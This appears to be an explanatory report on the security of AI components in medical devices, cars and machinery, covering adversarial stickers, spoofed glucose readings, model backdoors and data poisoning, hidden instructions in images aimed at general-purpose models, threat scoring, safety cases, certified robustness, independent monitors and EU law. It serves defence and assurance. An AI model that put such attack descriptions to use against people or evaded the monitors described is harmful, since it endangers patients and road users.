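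Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested an attack of this kind on a prediction model. Their intended target was DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app, but its method is secret, so they used a published research model instead. They ran the model on eight weeks of recorded data from six patients and replaced the sensor's readings with false high ones. The attacker has to break into the Bluetooth connection and read the patient's meals and past doses from the phone, so that the false readings fit them.

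The attack counted as successful when the model predicted high glucose for a patient whose level was normal or low. For low levels after a meal, the success rate ranged from 28 per cent for one patient to 100 per cent for another. It was higher for fasting patients, because the attacker needed a smaller change to make their glucose appear high. These rates measure false predictions, which nobody used to calculate or deliver a dose.

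The formula above, which contains no AI, also gave a wrong result when it used the false reading. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unprotected sensors are dangerous than that neural networks have a special weakness. The same researchers examined 20 authorised AI devices and found known flaws in equipment that several of the devices can use. The maker of IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, had considered the security of its own software. But a compatible camera came with a Windows 7 computer whose known flaws could let an attacker change the pictures.

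An attacker could also target the controller instead of the sensor readings. *KnowSafe* (2023) describes 17,640 simulations with 20 virtual patients, in which a program changed values inside research versions of an insulin controller. In some runs, the program repeated an old reading. If the reading stays at 180 while the patient's real glucose level falls to 80, the pump may continue to give insulin. *GlucOS* considers an attacker who, without touching the equipment, serves the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate so that the sensor's genuine readings mislead the model.

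*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describes a system in which the patient approves each dose on her phone. This helps if she is awake and notices that she feels shaky even though the app shows 250, but it can't protect her from an automatic pump while she is asleep. An independent limit on the pump can protect her then, if it covers a long enough period. A limit of one unit an hour would still allow three units in three hours, more than the overdose in the example.

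### When monitors and hospitals stop working

On 30 January 2025, the FDA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that shows vital signs such as heart rate. Resellers also sold the device under other names. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) said that an unauthorised user might control the monitor remotely.

CISA (2025) found what it called a backdoor in every version of the monitor's software that it analysed. It was a function that connects the monitor to a fixed internet address and lets it download and run unchecked files, not a backdoor in a trained model. According to CISA, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the address belonged to a university with no connection to the manufacturer. The word "backdoor" describes what the function allows and does not prove that someone put it there to do harm.

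An intruder could make such a monitor show a steady pulse while the patient's heart is failing, so no nurse would come. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate would also make wrong predictions if it used the same readings. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* adds that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once. When the warning came out, the FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the flaws, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*. A patch is now available.

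Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to restore them, have caused documented harm. On 3 June 2024, the Qilin group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital groups cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. One of them, King's College Hospital, later investigated the unexpected death of a patient during the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the investigation found several contributing factors, one of which was that the attack caused a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

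The BBC also cites a count by the *Health Service Journal* of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case and moderate harm in 14. Hospitals elsewhere remain vulnerable. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity incident in October 2026 led the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics.

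Such an outage can do more harm if a hospital has come to depend on AI. Suppose software moves scans with a suspected brain bleed to the front of the queue. If the software goes down and a patient's scan is behind 12 others that take 10 minutes each to read, the patient waits two hours. The wait would have been the same before the hospital bought the software, unless staff had another way to pick out urgent cases. But if the hospital has since cut the number of radiologists because the software worked so well, the wait will be longer than it was before.

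### Why attack the AI at all?

An intruder who can change a CT scan can probably do a lot of other damage, such as deleting a patient's allergy from the records or encrypting everything and demanding a ransom. How much scan tampering adds to the risk depends on the access that each attack requires.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours added to or removed from CT scans | Radiologists and a research model | Access to the hospital network |
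| Altered thyroid ultrasound | Research model | Control of the images and repeated queries to the model |
| Instructions in cancer images | General-purpose models | Access to the image or the request |
| Instructions in surgical video | General-purpose models | Control of the link between camera and model |
| Instructions in requests for advice | General-purpose chatbots | Malicious code in the user's browser |
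| False articles in training data | Research language model | A website |
| False glucose readings | Research model in place of an authorised app | The Bluetooth connection and read access to the phone |

The objection is convincing for attacks from inside the hospital's network, at least when the attacker wants money. Ransomware works because the victim notices it, whereas a criminal earns nothing by quietly altering scans. The objection is much weaker for hidden instructions and false articles, because the attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's network.

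The known cases also support the objection, since the experiments used recorded data, simulations and test conversations, and harmed no patients. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their poisoning scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. These studies contain no confirmed injury from a deliberate attack on the AI inside an authorised device, though none of them was a systematic search for one.

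Some attackers have reasons to avoid notice. Elnawawy and colleagues note that former US vice president Dick Cheney had his pacemaker's wireless functions turned off for fear of assassination. A wrong insulin dose could look like an accident, whereas a failure of a hospital's computers is obvious. Doctors may also miss a model's wrong result because healthy values vary widely between patients, or because they rarely perform the procedure and have no earlier readings to compare with it.

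Suppose a model that reads scans normally misses 10 per cent of cancers, and a backdoor makes it also miss 5 per cent of the cancers it would otherwise have found. At a hospital that scans 100 patients with cancer a year, the model would normally miss about 10, though chance alone often moves that number up or down by three. With the backdoor it would miss 14 or 15, which staff could easily mistake for chance. If ten such hospitals combined their results, they would expect 100 misses, give or take about 10, so 145 would be a clear sign that something was wrong.

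The hospitals can detect this only by combining their results after the missed cancers have come to light. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. They also say that many hospitals avoid large-scale comparisons of patient records for fear of breaking privacy law, even though US and European rules allow some analysis for security purposes.

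## What evidence can show that an AI component is secure enough to be safe?

Manufacturers need evidence of security before a product goes on sale, because if a hospital discovers a poisoned model only by counting missed cancers, it is too late for those patients. They can analyse possible attacks, build a safety case, test the model or prove some of its properties, and design the rest of the product so that a successful attack on the model does little harm. The design usually gives the strongest evidence, because it can include a simple monitor, which engineers can check far more completely than a neural network. A good design can also help against attacks that nobody foresaw, although attackers may be able to misuse its protective functions.

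### A sticker on a stop sign

A threat analysis is a structured list of possible attacks, rated by impact and feasibility. For vehicles, the usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international cybersecurity standard. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) note in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out the steps but not how to carry them out. As an example of a possible attack, someone might use a printed sticker to hide a stop sign from a car that finds stop signs with a camera and stops at them by itself.

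The analyst first names the asset, or what needs protection. Here it is the car's list of detected signs, which has to match the signs on the road. The possible damage is that the car enters a junction at 50 km/h and hits another car. The standard has four levels of impact, from negligible to severe, and a potentially fatal collision is severe.

The analyst then describes the attack path. The attacker uses a freely available network to develop a pattern, prints it and sticks it on the sign at night. When the car arrives, its network misses the sign, and no other part of the car has information about the sign.

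Next comes feasibility. In one of the standard's example methods, the analyst gives points for everything the attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the scale. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An analyst might score the sticker like this:

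| What the attacker needs | Attacker who develops the pattern | Attacker who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 (low feasibility) | 5 (high feasibility) |

Finally, the analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. The sticker attack therefore has a risk value of 3 if the attacker has to invent the pattern and 5 if they can download it.

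The result also depends on the method. The simplest one in the standard looks only at how close the attacker has to get, and it rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. Another method multiplies four scores:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the kind of access, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. V is 0.20 for physical access, and C, P and U can be at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so E can't exceed 0.91. Any E up to 1.05 counts as very low. An analyst who treats the sticker as a physical attack would give it a risk of 2 by either method. But the access categories describe access to the car's own components, and an attacker with a sticker never touches the car, so another analyst could reasonably choose a different category.

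Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, found the same problem with attacks on a car's chips. Under the points method, one electromagnetic-pulse attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the technique. They argue that a low feasibility rating is a claim that the product resists the attack. They therefore rate how feasible an attack is for someone who copies it, and assume the product has no resistance until there is evidence of it. Under that rule, the sticker attack is rated 5.

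### How good are the ratings?

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) analysed a similar sticker, which makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rated the impact high, the feasibility medium and the risk high. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement and do not come from incident data.

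Experiments can provide better evidence than judgement. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) rebuilt a published attack that uses stickers on traffic signs. In simulation, the attack worked in 70 per cent of views. This fell to 7 per cent when they made the sticker slightly crooked, with an error in its printed colour, and also varied the brightness, colour saturation and perspective. In the laboratory, with a real stop sign, a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether the attack worked.

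Although both researchers knew the field, they could not find a dependable way to make such stickers in the time they had. They concluded in 2023 that this should lower the threat rating for the time being, but that the likelihood of a real attack was hard to estimate. AI coding agents have since helped people adapt published software to factor RSA numbers, and could probably help an attacker rebuild a published attack too. Analysts therefore have to repeat the rating as tools improve.

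The last step is risk treatment. The carmaker can avoid the risk by removing the function, reduce it, share it, for example through insurance, or accept it and record why. Suppose it adds a map that lists stop signs. The attacker must now corrupt the map as well, and if that takes an expert several months and some restricted information, the total rises to 27 points. Feasibility is then very low and the risk falls to 2. But a newly installed sign isn't on the map yet, so the risk from an attack on that sign is still 5. Since the standard's example method uses the most feasible path, the overall risk stays at 5 until the carmaker deals with new signs too.

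Treatment should also start with the easiest attack. Breier and Hou compare attack paths that lead to the same damage, and if one is at least as harmful as the others and no harder in any respect, they deal with it first. For example, putting a bin bag over the stop sign hides it from every car and needs no expertise. A map protects against both the bag and the sticker, while training the network on manipulated pictures protects only against the sticker.

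A finished threat analysis is evidence that the team considered a given attack and decided what to do about it. It can't establish that the list of attacks is complete, and its risk values, such as 4, are ranks rather than probabilities. The impact scale is also of little use for judging risk to a fleet, because the highest rating, "severe", applies whether one person could die or a thousand. EVITA, an earlier method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, does have a separate top score for life-threatening injuries in several vehicles.

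### Ten million miles without an accident

A safety case connects the threat analysis to the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car stops at stop signs even if someone has tampered with them". Evidence consists of facts, such as test results. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Safety cases date from the British nuclear industry of the 1960s, and some regulators now require them for automated vehicles.

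The argument is easy to neglect when the evidence looks impressive. Suppose a carmaker supports its claim about stop signs with 10 million miles of driving without an accident. This is good evidence about ordinary accidents if future driving resembles past driving. With no accidents in N miles, the true accident rate is below 3/N per mile with 95 per cent confidence, which here means less than one accident in 3.3 million miles.

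To include attacks, write the chance of an accident per mile as

a + q × s

where a is the rate of ordinary accidents, q is the chance of meeting an attack in any given mile, and s is the chance that the attack causes an accident. If nobody attacked during the 10 million miles, q was zero, so q × s was zero whatever the value of s. A car that every sticker fools and a car that no sticker fools would have produced exactly the same record. The miles therefore contain no information about s.

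Now suppose someone publishes a pattern and cars start to encounter it once every 100,000 miles. If half of these encounters end in an accident, there is one accident every 200,000 miles, about 17 times the rate the carmaker thought it had ruled out.

Even if attacks have been rare so far, the carmaker's past miles are a poor guide to q, because q depends on what people decide to do. The miles would also be some evidence about s if people had attacked the cars and failed. But accident statistics don't include failed attacks, so the carmaker would have to look for them in its camera recordings.

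*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks at each stage of development, not simply because no aircraft crashed during tests. It also notes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, although people have tried to combine them. This separation is a problem in a car that someone can attack, because the safety team may assume that the camera's software is genuine, while the security team may never learn that braking depends on that software.

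One remedy is to write the objections into the safety case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, use Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which these objections are called defeaters. The developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the claim about stop signs, the defeaters might be that the testers tried only published stickers, that the map is six weeks old, and that the same update server supplies the map and the network. The developers could answer the first with more tests and the second with faster map updates. The third is more serious because an intruder on that server could compromise both protections at once.

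A safety case works only if someone wants to find the objections to it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to confirm what the company has already decided. An outside team paid to find flaws in the argument has better incentives than the department that has to meet the launch date.

A safety case also goes out of date. Lee and Zhu's team point out that a model's supplier may update it outside the product maker's control, so the evidence may describe a model that is no longer in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents software that rewrites parts of the argument when verification results change. It also proposes reopening a claim when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 95 per cent. Automation can keep the documents consistent, but people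 still have to notice new kinds of attack.

### What a failed attack proves

The carmaker has to attack its own product to learn about s. If testers try a sticker 300 times and it never works, they can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent. But this result holds only for that sticker, on that car, in those conditions, and a real attacker will look for a different sticker.

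A failed attack may also mean that the testers did a poor job. The attack that Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt had a published success rate of about 78 per cent. When they developed the stickers with a different set of simulated views, the average success rate fell to 55 per cent. A carmaker could get a reassuring result by choosing the wrong settings. A successful attack is more informative, because it proves that the weakness exists.

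### Proof within a radius

A proof that small changes to the input won't alter a network's answer covers even changes that nobody has tried, which a test can't do. Randomised smoothing is one of the few methods that can provide such proofs for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its best-known guarantee in 2019.

The method changes how the network gives its answer. Instead of classifying a picture once, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer wins. If pA is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, pB is the share for the runner-up and σ is the strength of the noise, then no alteration smaller than

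R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. To measure the size of an alteration, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. When an attacker alters the picture, the whole cloud moves with it. In the worst case, the boundary between "stop sign" and "no sign" is a flat wall. If 99 per cent of the cloud is on the correct side, its centre must be 2.33 standard deviations from the wall. The attacker has to push the centre all that way before "stop sign" loses its majority. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the distance is 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16. The formula gives the same result for pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

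R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

A sticker is much larger than this. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 pixels and 7,500 colour values. If the attacker changes each value by 0.5, the size of the alteration is

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

or about 37 times the radius. Within the guarantee, the attacker could change only five of the 7,500 values by 0.5, which is less than two pixels. The proof does cover a faint change across the whole patch, of about three shades in 256, but nobody needs to print anything so faint.

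More noise would increase the radius, but to reach 43 with the same shares, σ would have to be about 19, and nothing would remain visible in a picture whose values run from 0 to 1. More copies wouldn't help much either. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same answer, the radius would be only about 1.9 at 99.9 per cent confidence. A car also can't run its network 100,000 times for each picture when its camera might take 30 a second.

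In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues guaranteed a large network's correct answers for 71 per cent of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, against alterations of size up to 0.5. That is impressive for a network of this size, but the alteration made by the sticker in the example is 86 times larger than that limit.

Other proofs deal with patches. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, masks parts of the picture in many positions and compares the network's answers. If the network recognises the clean picture wherever two masks are placed, no patch that fits under one mask can change the final answer, whatever its colours. For patches of up to 2 per cent of the picture, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, the guarantee held for 62 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

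This is much closer to what a carmaker needs. But both results are about naming the main object in a single photograph. A car has to find every sign and pedestrian in a large moving scene, and a mask that covers a sticker on a distant sign may also cover most of the sign. The carmaker would also have to assume a maximum patch size in advance, and an attacker could use a bigger patch.

### Designing for a fooled network

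Since neither tests nor proofs can rule out a successful sticker attack, engineers have to design the car assuming that one will succeed. Adding a second kind of sensor is an obvious start, but the rule for combining the sensors' outputs also matters. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others, either by hiding a real obstacle or by creating a false one.

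| The car stops if an obstacle is reported by | Real obstacle missed | Stop for a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, the carmaker can reduce one danger only by increasing the other. A third sensor reduces both, provided that no single attack can fool two sensors at once.

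Engineers can also add a monitor, the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby put around a learned part. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one, FAME, meant to keep a model's output within safe limits whatever happens inside the model. In the stop sign example, the rule could be that the car may not enter a junction at more than 20 km/h unless the map gives it priority. The monitor needs only the car's speed, its position and the map, so engineers can examine every combination that matters.

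Abeywickrama and colleagues did this kind of work for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. They used model checking, in which a program goes through every state that a model of the controller can reach. Their results concern the controller, not a neural network. The controller works with a few numbers, such as radiation level and battery charge, and the proof assumes that these numbers are correct. Similarly, if an attacker shifts the car's estimate of its position, the monitor at the junction will work as designed but apply the rule for the wrong place.

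The monitor also runs on a chip that someone may attack. Many safety-critical chips have two processor cores that run the same program and compare results. This catches random faults, but Breier and Hou cite work in which researchers successfully disturbed such chips, even though the chips were certified to the highest automotive safety level. Equipment that disturbs a chip's voltage can cost only tens of US dollars. The attacker needs physical access, so the attack mainly endangers one car at a time, unless the disturbed chip reveals a key that many cars share.

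Limits on commands help even when the AI is wrong and the monitor has no better information. In simulation, a fake stop sign made a driving system brake as hard as it could. Suppose a car does this at 72 km/h, slowing at 8 m/s² and stopping in 25 metres. A driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows at 6 m/s², needs 63 metres to stop but has only 55, and hits the car. If the carmaker limits braking for signs to 3 m/s², the car takes 67 metres to stop and the driver behind has plenty of room. Full braking remains available for a pedestrian. With this limit, the car has to detect a real stop sign at least 67 metres away or approach more slowly.

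### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

Most of these protections end by putting the machine in a safe state, such as standing still, in which it can do no harm. An attacker can try to trigger that state on purpose, as with the false readings that shut down a plant, and this is easier when the system is more cautious.

The nuclear robot, for example, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes another. In both conditions it ignores its operator's commands, so that nobody can order it to do something unsafe. Once stopped, it stays where it is until someone fetches it. An attacker who could feed it a single false reading might therefore strand it, and the operator couldn't free it remotely. If the robot accepted commands in these conditions, an intruder who took over the operator's controls could drive it into a dangerous area.

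How serious this is depends on what else the attacker could do. Anyone can stop a car in a city street by stepping in front of it, so a laser that makes the car detect a wall that isn't there adds little. Breier and Hou accept this kind of reasoning only if the simpler attack has the same consequences. A false message from the company's server might stop a thousand robotaxis at once, which a person in the road can't do. On a motorway, stopping even one car in its lane may kill someone.

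Carmakers can't prevent every unnecessary stop, because a car that stops for a child will also stop for a convincing imitation of one. But they can make the car's response fit the evidence. If only one sensor reports an obstacle, the car could slow down and check again, and if its sensors fail on a motorway, it could pull over instead of stopping in the lane. The threat analysis should list the car's ability to keep moving as an asset, because otherwise the team may record every unnecessary stop as a safety success.

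### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems of production cars. ISO explains that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. It instead asks for an argument specific to each project, supported by evidence, and for regular re-evaluation once the cars are on the road. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI's safety requirements from sources such as the task, the range of possible inputs, the safety analysis and any weaknesses that appear in use.

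This approach can use numbers, but the carmaker has to supply them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It adds that nobody has yet done this satisfactorily for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

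ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI in safety functions generally, including machinery. As a technical report, it offers information rather than binding requirements. It discusses malicious inputs, backup systems that take over from the AI, supervision that keeps the AI within safe limits, and the use of different kinds of components. It also notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

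ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is titled "Requirements". BSI, the British standards body, says the scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The third part, which contains examples, was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments in April 2026.

Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor TR 5469 appears to set a numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed. A single percentage would be easy to misuse. For example, the average success rate of 6.67 per cent in the car park tests would meet a limit of 10 per cent, but two of the attacks worked every time, and an attacker would use one of those. A useful limit would have to apply to the best attack that a team can find with a stated amount of time, money and knowledge.

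The closest thing to such a limit is a category, for example "low or below", for how feasible an attack may still be after the carmaker has added its protections. Breier and Hou report that a forthcoming document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces this kind of target. Such a target is only as good as the evidence for the rating. For chips, Breier and Hou want test results from production-like hardware whenever an attack could do serious damage beyond a single vehicle. They give no credit for a description of the protective design. If a carmaker applied the same rule to the sticker, it would have to test finished cars, because a pattern that fools one of them may fool every car with the same network.

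## What does EU law demand of AI safety components, and how is machinery treated?

EU law will require manufacturers of high-risk AI to protect it against attacks, but the law sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. For AI in products, this duty starts on 2 August 2028. Machinery has been treated separately since July 2026, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers of AI for machinery mainly have to follow that regulation's general rules on tampering, which apply from 20 January 2027.

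### When a product's AI is high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024 and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess whether the product conforms. A model that sets doses in an insulin pump meets both conditions if a notified body must assess the pump.

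Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, alongside the law for that type of product. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission instead builds similar requirements into the product's own law. Almost nothing in the Act applies directly to Section B products except the test for high-risk AI and some rules on real-world trials.

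### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies (robustness), for example by having a backup, and must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance (cybersecurity).

The article requires manufacturers to consider data poisoning, model poisoning (here, tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial attacks on the model's inputs, and confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from a model. It also lists flaws in the model itself. Where appropriate, manufacturers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that attackers can exploit the ordinary IT around the model.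 A manufacturer that hardened its network but left its update server open would therefore have trouble showing compliance.

The same wrong output can be a robustness problem or a cybersecurity problem, depending on its cause. If an eye-screening model misses a diseased retina, that is a robustness problem when the cause is dust on the lens, but a cybersecurity problem when an intruder has altered the picture. Engineers might use the same remedy for both, but a manufacturer may have to prove robustness and cybersecurity separately.

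Article 15 sets no numerical requirements and does not say how to measure resistance to attacks. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to state in the instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it tested the system. A hospital could still find it hard to compare two models, because their manufacturers may have tested them against different attacks. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with research on machine learning and identifies shortcomings, which Nolte and colleagues hope the writers of the technical standards will take into account. Until those standards exist, each manufacturer has to decide what level of security is "appropriate" and be able to defend that decision to a notified body or a court.

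### A narrower definition with an exception

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. Members of the European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Under the original definition, a safety component either performed a safety function or endangered people or property if it failed. The Omnibus keeps this wording but adds that a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The manufacturer determines that purpose. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar aims no longer counts as a safety component.

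Under an exception to this change, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. Without the exception, a manufacturer could escape the duties by describing a model as an efficiency tool. For example, a model that plans the shortest path for a robot arm is meant to save time, but it is a safety component if a wrong path could swing the arm into a worker.

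The answer is less clear if a separate laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near, because the manufacturer could argue that a wrong path endangers nobody. The Omnibus does not settle whether to judge a failure with or without the other safeguards. If regulators accept the argument, manufacturers will have a legal reason to add independent protection, which is also good engineering. But the argument fails if an attacker can disable the scanner through the same network.

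The exception also does not mention damage to property. If a model that tunes a furnace could wreck the furnace but not hurt anyone, the manufacturer can probably treat it as a tool for optimising performance. This part of the law therefore offers little help to factory owners worried about sabotage of production.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Those for AI in products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027.

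### Machinery, medical devices and cars

Before the amendment, machinery was in Section A, so a manufacturer of an AI safety camera would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under each law.

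The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

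| | Machinery | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | B, since July 2026 | A | B |
| Where the AI-specific duties will be | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, alongside medical device law | Vehicle approval law |
| When they start | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | No fixed date |
| Article 15 applies directly | No | Yes | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act applies | Yes | No | No |

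Machinery and cars are both in Section B, but the Commission has a stricter task for machinery. For cars, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for type approval (an authority's certification of a vehicle design before sale). For machinery, it has to make sure the new rules reflect those requirements, and it has a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the AI Act's own requirements will not apply in place of the missing rules, because most of the Act no longer applies to machinery.

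Manufacturers of medical devices must still comply with both the AI Act and medical device law, but one notified body can check both in a single assessment. They may also face fewer overlapping duties, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A product's own law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act.

### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

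The Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. Its own definition of a safety component covers parts that are sold separately, perform a safety function and endanger people if they fail, but aren't needed for the machine to run. These parts can be software. If a robot manufacturer builds its own camera into its robot, the camera isn't a safety component under this definition, but the robot still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements.

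One of those requirements is protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The machine must also record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Such a record could have helped investigators find out what the attackers changed in an attack like Triton, though it would not have stopped the attack.

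A printed patch that hides a person from a camera doesn't alter any software, so the rule on corruption may not cover it. The rule on control systems probably does, because it requires them, where the circumstances and risks call for it, to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Several experiments with patches against robots have been published, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether the regulation covers poisoned training data, since the poisoning happens before the machine exists.

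The regulation sets further rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show that data to an authority for a year. No machine may change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

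A notified body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a camera that continues to learn in the factory, but probably not one whose network the manufacturer froze before sale, because its behaviour no longer evolves.

The frozen camera is in another category, devices that detect people. Its manufacturer may assess the camera without a notified body, but only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a legal presumption of compliance to anyone who follows it. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Unless that changes, the camera's manufacturer will probably need a notified body too.

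### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks of these products and sell them without known exploitable flaws. They must also fix new flaws for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter life. They should continue beyond five years if the product will stay in use longer, as is common with industrial control systems.

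This could help with old machines that no longer get updates, but the manufacturer sets the support period itself. The law does not require automatic updates in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. This exception is sensible for a robot in the middle of a shift, but it leaves the factory to install each fix in time.

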